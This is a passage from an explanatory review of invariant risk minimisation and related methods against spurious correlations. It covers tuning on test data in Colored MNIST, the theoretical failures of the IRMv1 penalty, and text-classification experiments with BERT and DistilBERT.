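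IRM and SD also outperformed ERM and balanced sampling on hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, labelled with 184 categories of diagnosis and procedure codes. Macro F1 was 10.3 for ERM, 12.6 with balanced sampling, 16.1 for SD and 18.3 for IRM. These are the lower of each pair of scores in the paper, because its column headings appear to be swapped. The summaries were split randomly into training and test sets, so the experiment tested performance on rare labels, not under changing conditions.

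SD's lead over ERM on the EUR-LEX tail halved to about 11 points when Chalkidis and Søgaard used a better network, which processes the document separately for each label. ERM's score rose from 19.4 to 33.7 with this network, while SD scored 44.5 and balanced sampling alone reached 41.2. SD also ranked the correct labels slightly less well than ERM, by about 2 points on the paper's ranking measure.

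Chalkidis and Søgaard explain these gains by how the models treat rare labels, rather than by the removal of spurious features. In their account, an ERM model specialises in the frequent labels and stops predicting many of the rare ones, some of which score zero. SD discourages the extreme confidence that leads a model to always predict "no" for a label. IRM was trained with the labels themselves as environments, so its gains are not evidence that it found features that stay reliable across hospitals or years.

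## How much of the gain depends on tuning, and on tuning with test data?

IRM and SD both have settings that ERM lacks, chiefly the weight of the penalty and the training step at which it starts. On Colored MNIST, researchers chose these settings with access to the test environment. Tuning on images with the training mix of colours would have given them no reason to prefer either method to ERM.

### The settings behind the Colored MNIST results

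*Gradient Starvation* lists the settings for its comparison:

| Method | Penalty weight | Penalty starts at | Total steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | – | 2,000 | 0.0001 |
| SD | 0.00002 | Step 450 | 2,000 | 0.0001 |
| IRM | 91,257.186 | Step 190 | 500 | 0.00049 |

The IRM values come from the code released with the original paper. *DivIL* (2025), a paper on models that become invariant to too much, still uses them and attributes them to a random search over 50 trials. The digits in 91,257.186 therefore come from one successful random draw and don't indicate a precise optimum.

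*Gradient Starvation* warns that access to the test environment "is not a valid assumption in general". It suggests that one might be able to tune SD without watching the test set, because SD's starting step coincides with the onset of ordinary overfitting. That is plausible, but the researchers noticed the match after the search, on a single dataset. The rule would also set only the starting step, not the penalty weight or the length of training.

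Tuning on test data usually inflates a score a little, because the best of many runs is partly lucky. That effect is small here, since the best of 50 networks guessing the labels of 10,000 test images would score only about 51%. The larger problem is that the test environment reverses the colour cue, so researchers can use its accuracies to learn which cue to distrust. The planted-cutout experiment on prostate slides also used test data for tuning and has the same weakness.

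Anyone who tuned on held-out training data rather than test data would reject IRMv1, because it scored 16.6 points below ERM in the original training environments. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings without using the test environment, both methods scored about 10% on reversed colours.

Validation data could favour IRMv1 over ERM without reversing the colour cue, however. A fixed model's expected accuracy changes linearly with the share of images whose colour matches the label, so the original accuracies imply that IRMv1 overtakes ERM once colour matches in fewer than about 66% of validation images, compared with 80% and 90% in the training environments. Whoever built the validation set would still have to know that colour was the cue to weaken.

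### Choosing models with differently weighted groups

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the choice of validation data matters on CelebA. For each method they trained nine models, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay. For each of seven values of α from −1 to 2, they selected the best model by Acc(α), their weighted average of group accuracies. Blond men receive about 91% of the weight at α = −1, 25% at α = 0, 0.9% at α = 1 and 0.02% at α = 2.

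IRMv1's test accuracy was among the least sensitive to α, but IRMv1 did not improve on ERM. Its stability is little evidence in its favour, because its penalty had little useful signal when each environment contained a single class. Group DRO, group upweighting and RUBi, which had raised mean per-group accuracy by about 7 to 8 points in the main comparison, varied most on blond men.

Shrestha and colleagues don't comment on SD in this experiment, but a rough calculation from the group accuracies in their main comparison puts SD 8.3 points above ERM at α = 0 and 2.5 points below it at α = 1. The two tie at about α = 0.55. Someone who validated on CelebA's natural proportions would therefore choose ERM, even though SD was 30.5 points better on blond men.

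A single setting can matter as much as the choice of method. One setting in LfF controls how strongly its helper network relies on easy cues, and the original version fixes it at 0.7. With that value, Shrestha and colleagues measured 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on the other groups. They chose 0.1 instead, which gave the best mean per-group accuracy but lowered accuracy on blond men to 46.1%.

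### How long to train before the penalty starts

Until the penalty starts, the network trains exactly as it would under ERM. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) varied the length of this first phase on Colored MNIST from 0 to 250 passes through the data for nine methods, including IRMv1 and SD. For IRMv1 and SD, each pass was one update, so the numbers are comparable with the 190 and 450 steps above.

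Without an ERM phase, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. Too long a phase could also cost more than 20% in accuracy, and the best length differed between methods. These are the test accuracies for three ways of starting:

| Method | Random start | After ERM training | On frozen "rich" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| IRMv1 | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| SD | 49.8% | 65.5% | 70.4% |

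From a random start, IRMv1 and SD still scored 26.7 and 22.5 points higher than ERM, although neither did much better than guessing. The figures in the middle column are also optimistic, because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the penalty weight, the length of the ERM phase and the stopping point, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

The linear example from the discussion of IRMv1 shows how a strong penalty can block training from a start near zero. Suppose the model can use only X1, with coefficient b, so that the right answer is b = 1. Summed over the environments with s = 1 and s = 4:

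loss = 5(1 − b)² + 5

penalty = 68 × b²(1 − b)²

The penalty is zero at b = 0 and b = 1 and rises to a peak between them. Starting from b = 0, gradient descent in small steps reaches b = 1 only if λ is below about 0.59. At λ = 5, about where the X1 rule begins to score better than the ERM rule, it stops at b = 0.015, and the model's predictions are close to zero. Starting from b between 0.5 and 1, it reaches b = 1 at any λ.

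Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou found that the IRMv1, V-REx and SD penalties are similarly low in a region near zero in a simplified, two-cue version of Colored MNIST. ERM training moves the network out of that region, but the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one can also lead uphill. They conclude that the effect of the length of the ERM phase is "essentially unpredictable".

Results also depend on when training stops. Another experiment started with a network that had learned shape from images without colour, then trained it on coloured images with the largest penalty weight tried for each method. Under all six methods tested, including IRMv1 and SD, accuracy moved away from its starting level as the network came to rely more on colour. So a penalty that is too strong for training from scratch can still be too weak to keep a network at a good solution.

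Their remedy is to build better features first, and the last column of the table shows the results. One network trains as usual and learns colour. A second has to do well both on the images the first got right and on those it got wrong, which pushes it towards shape. A third learns to reproduce the outputs of both, and the researchers then freeze its features and train only a final classifier on them. IRMv1 and SD scored within a point of each other, though the researchers still used the test set to choose the penalty weights and stopping points.

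On Camelyon17, the tumour data from several hospitals, the researchers did not use the test hospital for tuning. They compared two permitted rules, one using held-out images from the training hospitals and the other using images from a separate validation hospital:

| Method and start | Tuned on training hospitals | Tuned on another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| IRMv1 after ERM training | 68.6% | 68.5% |
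| ERM on frozen rich features | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| IRMv1 on frozen rich features | 78.0% | 79.1% |

With ordinary features, IRMv1 gained 2.0 points under one rule and lost 1.7 under the other. Both differences are small compared with the standard deviations over five runs, which were between 6 and 10 points. The richer features raised ERM by 8 to 12 points, and IRMv1 added almost nothing to that. Using richer features also introduced a new setting, the number of networks trained to discover them. With three networks instead of two, ERM's accuracy fell to about 73%.

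### Batch size and the choice of test environment

IRM's original code computes each update from all 50,000 training images at once. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tried batches of 1,024 images instead. They also replaced the single test environment with 19, in which colour disagrees with the label in anything from 5% to 95% of images. Average accuracy over these environments was as follows:

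| Method | Full batch | Small batch |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% |
| IRM Games | 65.7% | 67.7% |

The difference between IRMv1's best and worst environments also shrank, from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Small batches may help, as the researchers argue, because their randomness lets training escape poor solutions. But the researchers retuned the methods for small batches and kept the original settings for full batches. Their settings also imply that the small-batch runs made nearly 10,000 updates and the full-batch runs 500, so batch size may not account for all of the improvement.

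The choice of test environments had a much larger effect on the apparent gain. ERM averaged 49.2% over the 19 environments, so IRMv1's lead was 18 to 19 points, compared with 49.8 points in the original test. The ranking of methods also changed. IRM Games beat IRMv1 in the usual environment, where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, but did worse than IRMv1 where colour was wrong less than 40% of the time.

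The full-batch figures suggest why. Accuracy under IRM Games varied by 8.8 points across environments, and its average was lower than IRMv1's. It could lead in the usual test environment only if its accuracy rose as colour became more misleading. The model had probably learned to predict slightly against colour, which raises accuracy there.

Nearly all the methods lost accuracy when Zhang, Sharma and colleagues made the hidden layers wider than the 390 units in IRM's published settings.

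With small batches, IRMv1 did little or no better than ERM on real photographs. It gained 0.1 points on a CelebA task (classifying smiling, with hair colour as the spurious feature) and lost 0.5 on VLCS and 1.0 on PACS.

### Sensitivity to the penalty weight in recent studies

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to a limited set of training environments. It proposes extending the penalty to simulated variations of those environments.

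A method can be less sensitive to tuning, at least on artificial data. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, raising the weight of a different invariance penalty from 0.5 to 5 changed out-of-distribution accuracy by at most about 5 points. In the two harder settings, accuracy was highest at the largest weight tried, so the best weight may be larger still.

Grunenwald and colleagues trained IRM on a text-classification task with actors' names as the spurious feature, and measured the model's reliance on the names as well as its accuracy. Every penalty weight they tried, from 10 to 100, reduced that reliance compared with ERM, but the weight that reduced it most did not give the best accuracy. The strongest penalty was too strong for positive examples, where the names pushed predictions in the opposite direction, and too weak for negative examples, where the names kept some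 of their original effect.

### What to check before believing a reported gain

- Find out which data the researchers used to choose the penalty weight, its starting step and the stopping point. If they used the test distribution, the result shows what the method can do with that help.
- See whether ERM received the same number of trials, the same number of updates and the same selection rule.
- Look for results at neighbouring settings. A gain that vanishes when the penalty starts 50 steps later will be hard to reproduce, and a best value at the edge of the search range means that the search was too narrow.
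- Compare the score with guessing as well as with ERM, especially if the test reverses a cue.
- Ask for accuracy at several strengths of the spurious feature, including its strength in training.
- Check every group and class, because the selection rule may have traded one against another.

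## Why can the invariance penalty be satisfied without removing the spurious feature?

Even perfect tuning would not prevent every failure of IRM. Theorists have described several kinds of model that use the spurious feature and still have a penalty at or near zero. Some have such a low penalty only because IRMv1 is an approximation, while others satisfy the exact IRM constraint.

### A two-cue example

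Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour. The inputs and the label each take the value +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of examples in every environment. Colour disagrees with it in 20% of examples in one training environment and 25% in the other. The loss is half the squared error, and the analysis assumes unlimited data.

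Let a be the model's output when both cues are +1, and b its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The outputs for the opposite inputs are −a and −b. A model that ignores colour has a = b. If colour disagrees with the label at rate β, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

This equation has to hold at both β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. Subtracting one version from the other leaves 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the model either is the shape rule (a = b = 0.8) or always outputs zero. If a + b = 1.25, then a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the reverse, and both of these models use colour.

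| Model | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero IRMv1 penalty, lowest training loss | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches the model in the third row, which relies on colour more than ERM does, so a stronger penalty makes the problem worse here. The exact constraint excludes this model because, when its output is 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, so no single prediction is best in both. The IRMv1 penalty doesn't detect this difference because it only tests the effect of rescaling all outputs together.

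More environments of this kind would not help, because the equation is linear in β and a model that satisfies it at two values of β satisfies it at all of them. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the first three models differ only in confidence. All three predict the label that shape indicates when the cues conflict, and all three are right 90% of the time.

Solving the equations for other error rates shows that the two extra solutions exist only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. The original Colored MNIST has neither solution, because shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time.

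Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks with 100 random settings for each method. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the version with 10% disagreement, the two losses were about equal, although the theory predicts that a perfectly optimised IRMv1 model would do worse than ERM.

Even exact IRM can choose badly between two invariant features, because it picks the one with the lower training loss. In another example from the same paper, the feature with the lower training loss is zero more and more often in some new environments, and a zero gives no information about the label.

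### Fewer environments than spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied exact IRM with unlimited data in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, core and spurious features follow normal distributions whose means depend on the class, and the spurious means also change between environments. They proved that linear IRM finds the best core-only classifier if and only if there are more training environments than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases.

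Suppose every feature has variance 1 and the core feature has a mean of 1 for class 1. Two spurious features have means of 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. All means change sign for class 0. Each spurious feature's mean differs between the environments, but their sum has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2 in both. By IRM's criterion, the sum is as invariant as the core feature.

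A classifier that uses the core feature and this sum is 99.0% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the core feature alone, so IRM selects it. If the spurious means become −2 and −1 in a new environment, the classifier's accuracy falls to 6.8%. A third training environment with means of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum, because the sum's mean there is 2.

In general, each environment adds one equation that a combination of spurious features has to satisfy. If there are no more equations than features, a solution exists. Photographs probably contain many spurious features, and PACS has only three training environments at a time, so by this theorem IRM should fail there even if the optimisation is perfect. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two environments, which are enough to rule out such a solution.

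Arjovsky and colleagues had already called their own, similar requirement pessimistic. They found in experiments that two environments were often enough and suggested that in those problems only the causal features could match across both.

### Models that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that almost satisfies the penalty but behaves like ERM elsewhere:

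1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, pass only the core features to the classifier.
3. Outside them, pass on everything, and classify as ERM would.

The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. With 100 spurious features and one reasonable ball size, it is less than four in a million. The penalty is therefore tiny, and distinguishing this model from an invariant one would take an enormous dataset. But in a test environment far from the training ones, nearly every example lies outside the balls. If the spurious features are strong enough and their correlation with the label reverses there, the error can exceed 97%.

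This proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also depends on environments that barely overlap.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows a more practical version of the problem, in which a network can recognise the environment. Suppose 90% of the images in one environment belong to class 1, but only 10% in the other. A model that identifies the environment and predicts 90% or 10% to match is perfectly calibrated in both. No value of its representation occurs in both environments, so IRM has no shared value at which to compare them.

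They built a three-colour version of Colored MNIST with these class shares and linked colour to both class and environment with strength ρ. At ρ = 0.8, a rule that guesses the environment from the colour and then the class from the environment is right 81.5% of the time in training, compared with 75% for a rule based on shape. In the test environment, the colour rule would be right 35% of the time.

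Their remedy adds a second penalty, which pushes the features of each class to have the same distribution in every environment. A representation that encodes the environment violates this. They tried two versions and selected models without using test data. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs:

| ρ | ERM | IRM | IRM with matching, two versions | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
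| 0.80 | 30.2% | 58.0% | 67.1%, 70.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 27.8% | 50.6% | 58.5%, 63.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.90 | 24.6% | 49.3% | 49.0%, 49.3% | 73.6% |

Matching added 8 to 13 points at the two lower strengths. It added nothing at the highest, where both IRM and the repaired versions performed at the level of guessing. Balancing the classes within each environment did not help.

iWildCam seems to meet the conditions for this failure, because a fixed background can identify a wildlife camera and the mix of species differs between cameras. But nobody has shown that this failure caused IRM's poor result there.

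### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can interpolate its training data, meaning that it classifies every example correctly. With cross-entropy, an example with margin m contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ) to the derivative that IRMv1 squares. This contribution has a magnitude of 0.033 at a margin of 5 and 0.0005 at a margin of 10. If all margins reach 10, the penalty in each environment is about 0.0000002, whether the network reached those margins by using shape, using colour or memorising images.

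Yoshida and Slavakis proved a more general version in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. This holds because a curve that never goes below zero can't be both very low and very steep unless its slope changes abruptly.

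A small penalty doesn't prove that the model uses the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, supplied that step for linear classifiers with many more inputs than examples. Two environments share a core direction in the input space, while the strength of a spurious direction differs between them. The argument runs as follows:

1. With so many inputs, any part of the weights that is not a combination of training examples is almost unrelated to either direction, so it hardly affects predictions on new data.
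2. The useful part of the weights is therefore a weighted sum of training examples. To fit every example with some margin, it has to give enough weight to those from the environment where the spurious feature is strong.
3. Those examples bring the spurious direction with them. If it is strong enough relative to the core direction, the classifier does no better than chance at some strength of the cue.

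Some classifiers in this setting interpolate (fit all the data) and ignore the spurious feature, but no learning method can reliably find them. A method that does not interpolate can succeed on the same data.

Wald and colleagues checked this in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. With few inputs, IRM had better worst-case accuracy than ERM. As the number of inputs grew past about 100, every standard method began to fit the training data perfectly, and IRM's results became almost identical to ERM's.

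This plausibly explains many of the ties between IRM and ERM on photographs. It also fits IRMv1's success on the original Colored MNIST, where its training accuracy was only 70.8%, far from interpolation. It doesn't explain why IRM sometimes does much worse than ERM.

### Limited data

Small samples cause the opposite problem, in which even the right model violates the constraint. Kamath and colleagues changed the rate at which shape disagrees with the label from exactly 25% in all three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similarly small changes for colour. Samples could easily vary this much. Only the model that always outputs zero still had a penalty of exactly zero. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but a very large one pushes the model towards useless predictions.

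The penalty is also weaker when the environments are similar. For a related linear model, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) derives an invariance penalty proportional to the square of the difference in cue strength between environments. Halving the difference cuts the penalty to a quarter, so sampling noise can obscure it more easily. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the cue's strength between environments in their text-classification study.

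Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out how much data IRM needs. If the spurious feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. IRM gets close to the right answer if the relationship is linear or polynomial and there are enough sufficiently different environments. Under their bound, however, halving the distance to the right answer takes 16 times as many examples.

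If the full input has the same relation to the label in every environment, which is called covariate shift, IRM and ERM reach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. The researchers built a Colored MNIST of this kind by leaving the labels unflipped and linking colour to the label through their choice of which images to keep. IRM and ERM performed about equally on it, even though colour agreed with the label at the usual rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. IRM did better than ERM on three versions with flipped labels, but in one of them, where the flips influenced the colour, its error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

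### Why noisy labels favour IRM

Qiao and Low studied the effect of flipped labels directly in *Understanding Domain Generalization*. Their theorem concerns linear classifiers with more input dimensions than training examples. It assumes that the core features predict the true label perfectly but need larger weights than the spurious ones. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising exceptions to a rule also increases the weights.

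Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in 99% of 1,000 training examples. Without label noise, the core rule has no exceptions to memorise and the spurious rule has 10. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the core rule has 250 exceptions and the spurious rule about 255. The core rule's advantage falls from 10 exceptions to about 5, so a model is more likely to learn the simpler spurious rule. In general, with n examples, agreement γ and noise rate η, the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) exceptions.

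The effect is stronger in Colored MNIST because colour is assigned using the label after the flip, so the flips make shape a weaker cue than colour without weakening colour.

Label noise hurts IRM less because the penalty makes flipped labels harder to memorise. For a single example, the penalty is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then falls back towards zero. With λ = 100, training pushes an example at a margin of 1 back towards 0. Past the peak, larger margins reduce the penalty, so it no longer discourages memorisation in a network that has already memorised the data.

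On Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive with IRM when there was almost no label noise, and IRM's lead grew as Qiao and Low added more noise. In a longer run with 25% noise, ERM memorised many of the flipped labels, while IRM memorised far fewer.

If this resistance carried over to real images, adding noise should give IRM an advantage there too. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. They used the four groups as environments, and also made versions marked "+" with two mixed environments. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

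| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Waterbirds+ | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| CelebA+ | 65.4% | 62.4% |

IRM scored 1.3 to 3.8 points below ERM on all four. Without added noise, its scores had ranged from 3.0 points below ERM to 3.7 points above. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise noise. The two environments in the "+" datasets also differed by less than 2 percentage points in cue strength, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. Gender may also be harder to learn than hair colour, whereas the colour of a digit is easy to learn.

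### When exact IRM works

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that a solution to the exact two-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments that share the core relation. They did not assume linear relationships or normal distributions. For classification, the proof requires that:

- every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments;
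- the training data together cover all values of the core features;
- the representation has more dimensions than the core features;
- the core features never determine the label with certainty.

The first condition rules out failures caused by having too few environments, but it is hard to check in practice. Kamath and colleagues showed that almost any two environments satisfy a similar condition if the inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary analytically, a strong form of smoothness. Neither result fixes the problems with IRMv1, which Toyota and Fukumizu leave out of their analysis.

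### Repairs and their measured effects

If the core features determine the label, a model can add spurious features to them and still be invariant and error-free in training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) introduced the information bottleneck as a remedy for this case. As *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) formulates it, the goal is to find the representation with the lowest entropy, roughly the least information, among those that are invariant and predict well enough. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) also describes it as a remedy for cases where the core features are fully informative.

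A colour can carry less information than a shape, so low entropy alone does not identify the core feature. This variant's benefit was also inconsistent in Kolesnikov's ship-power tests, where it did slightly better than ERM on the real data but much worse on the simulated data.

Wald and colleagues propose avoiding interpolation at the stage where invariance is imposed. They fit one classifier per environment, then combine the outputs using only two weights, chosen under an invariance constraint. On Waterbirds, this method, with a fairness penalty in place of IRM's, reduced the gap in missed detections between backgrounds by an average of 20%, however many inputs the model had. The same penalty stopped working in an ordinary classifier once it interpolated the training data.

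In their 2025 repair, Yoshida and Slavakis square the derivative for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative values can't cancel. One version adds the variance of this penalty across environments. A second version puts extra weight on the environment where the penalty is largest, to imitate environments more extreme than those in the training data. In a linear simulation with two similar environments, the second version cut the error in the core coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22 and in the spurious ones from 0.46 to 0.21.

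The new penalty, which squares each example's derivative separately, has a different target from IRMv1's. On Colored MNIST, the ideal shape rule has a penalty of zero under IRMv1 but about 0.23 under the new penalty. The new penalty therefore also discourages confident predictions, somewhat as SD does, and some of its benefit may come from that.

With ResNet-18 networks, the test accuracies were:

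| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | Variance version | Largest-penalty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Colored FashionMNIST (clothing) | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 59.0% |

The variance version scored 3.4 points higher than IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and at most 0.5 points higher on the other datasets. On PACS, both versions scored below ERM.

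## When does invariant risk minimisation produce large gains?

The clearest evidence comes from text classification, where researchers have changed one condition at a time. IRM has beaten ERM by 30 to 60 points when a spurious feature predicted the training labels better than the text did, and its correlation with the labels varied in strength between environments and then reversed in the test. The gains were only a few points when researchers trained a whole language model.

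### The same recipe in a weak model and a strong one

Choe and colleagues applied the Colored MNIST setup to sentences from film reviews, with punctuation in place of colour. Each sentence was labelled "positive" or "negative" and ended with a full stop or an exclamation mark. They flipped the same share of labels as in Colored MNIST, and the punctuation mark matched the label as often as colour had. Their model averaged the vectors of a sentence's words, so it ignored word order.

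IRMv1 raised accuracy on the reversed test from 30.4% to 61.4%, close to the 61.5% that ERM reached without the planted marks. On new sentences with the training mix, it lost 13.5 points in one environment and 19.7 in the other. Choe and colleagues chose the settings using the reversed test set, so someone without such data might not find this solution.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, moved from toy data to realistic data in steps. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the toy version, with single letters for sentences, ERM scored 0% and IRM 100% once the cue reversed. The researchers then turned to real sentence pairs and trained all the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model. They added a marker to each pair that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and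 90% in the other:

| Marker agrees with label in test | ERM | IRM | ERM trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

Even when the marker was always wrong, IRM gained only 4.3 points, less than half of the 9.8 points that ERM had lost by relying on the marker. ERM lost little because BERT could get about 90% of the answers from the sentences, while the marker was right only 80% of the time in training. Dranker and colleagues also did not use the reversed data for tuning.

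They then tested cues that occur naturally. One is that the second sentence alone often reveals the answer, for instance by containing a negation. To build environments, they trained a helper model on only the second sentence and sorted the pairs by whether it predicted the answer correctly. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on pairs where this cue misleads, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on pairs where the cue helps.

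The other natural cue is word overlap, since a sentence that shares many words with the first often follows from it. On pairs where this cue misleads, IRM improved macro F1 by 1.5 points, well within the variation between runs. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 59.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points, on pairs where the second sentence follows despite little overlap. It fell from 80.7% to 77.8% on pairs where the sentences overlap but the second does not follow. On two test sets that other researchers had designed to expose such cues, IRM did no better than ERM.

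Dranker and colleagues built every environment in their study around a chosen cue. Grunenwald and colleagues incorrectly describe the study as also testing natural genres of text as environments.

### Nine combinations of task and shortcut

In their 2026 study, Grunenwald and colleagues used a more restricted model. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turned each text into 768 numbers. Its weights stayed frozen, and ERM and IRM trained only a linear layer on top. The researchers created a spurious feature in three ways:

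- The label determines the cue. They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- A hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word, which is called confounding. The word matched the hidden variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
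- Selection links the cue to the label. They inserted nothing, but chose texts in which an existing property, such as length, matched the label 70% or 90% of the time.

In the test, the cue always matched a wrong label. The tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful book reviews, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plots. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The last column is IRM's accuracy minus ERM's on new texts with the same mix as the training data.

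| Task | Source of the cue | ERM, reversed cue | IRM, reversed cue | Gain | Change, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | Label | 11.7% | 67.2% | +55.5 | −5.6 |
| Book reviews | Confounding | 50.1% | 63.8% | +13.7 | −3.6 |
| Book reviews | Selection | 54.4% | 72.1% | +17.7 | −5.5 |
| News topics | Label | 41.7% | 79.8% | +38.1 | −4.1 |
| News topics | Confounding | 24.4% | 69.9% | +45.5 | −11.7 |
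| News topics | Selection | 75.6% | 83.6% | +8.0 | −4.5 |
| Film genres | Label | 14.7% | 72.8% | +58.1 | −2.2 |
| Film genres | Confounding | 62.2% | 69.1% | +6.9 | −2.2 |
| Film genres | Selection | 20.9% | 70.1% | +49.2 | −7.8 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine cases. When the cue was reversed, IRM's accuracy stayed between 64% and 84%, while ERM's ranged from 12% to 76%, so the size of the gain depended mostly on how low ERM's accuracy was.

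The confounding results are less certain than the rest. In the paper's tuning runs, ERM scored higher than every version of IRM on confounded data, for all three tasks and at all four levels of label noise. The accompanying text states the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### A weak core feature

The tuning runs also show how much the gain depends on flipped training labels, which make the text itself a less reliable guide. These are accuracies on the reversed cue, with a penalty weight of 100 for IRM:

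| Task and source of the cue | ERM, no labels flipped | IRM, no labels flipped | ERM, 25% flipped | IRM, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, label | 41.2% | 67.6% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| News topics, label | 80.7% | 73.3% | 30.9% | 80.5% |
| Film genres, label | 51.6% | 68.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |
| Book reviews, selection | 55.5% | 71.1% | 27.3% | 67.3% |
| News topics, selection | 75.4% | 83.1% | 36.6% | 77.9% |
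| Film genres, selection | 54.2% | 70.7% | 12.6% | 68.5% |

Without flipped labels, IRM's effect ranged from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 26.4. With a quarter of the labels flipped, IRM gained 40 to 66 points, almost entirely because ERM got worse. The 49-point gain on film genres in the previous table probably has the same cause. ERM scored 20.9% there, which is close to its score with 20% of labels flipped (20.0%) and far from its score with none flipped.

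This helps explain why Dranker and colleagues found so little gain. Their marker had the same strengths as the inserted words that depended on the label, but they flipped no labels, and BERT could predict the labels well from the sentences. Choe and colleagues saw the same effect on Colored MNIST. Without flipped labels, ERM scored 92.7% on reversed colours and IRMv1 scored 91.0%.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on a naturally occurring spurious feature, the gender of the people described in 397,000 short biographies. The biographies are labelled with profession and gender, and most of the nurses, for example, are women. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that gender matched the profession's usual one in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. The test set contained only exceptions, such as male nurses and female physicians. Average accuracy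 on this set was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM, and IRM did better on every pair.

The gain was larger when the two professions were hard to tell apart. IRM gained an average of 43.9 points on the five pairs with the most similar biographies, as measured by DistilBERT, and 26.9 points on five very different pairs. On attorneys and paralegals, the closest pair, IRM gained 38.8 points but reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing.

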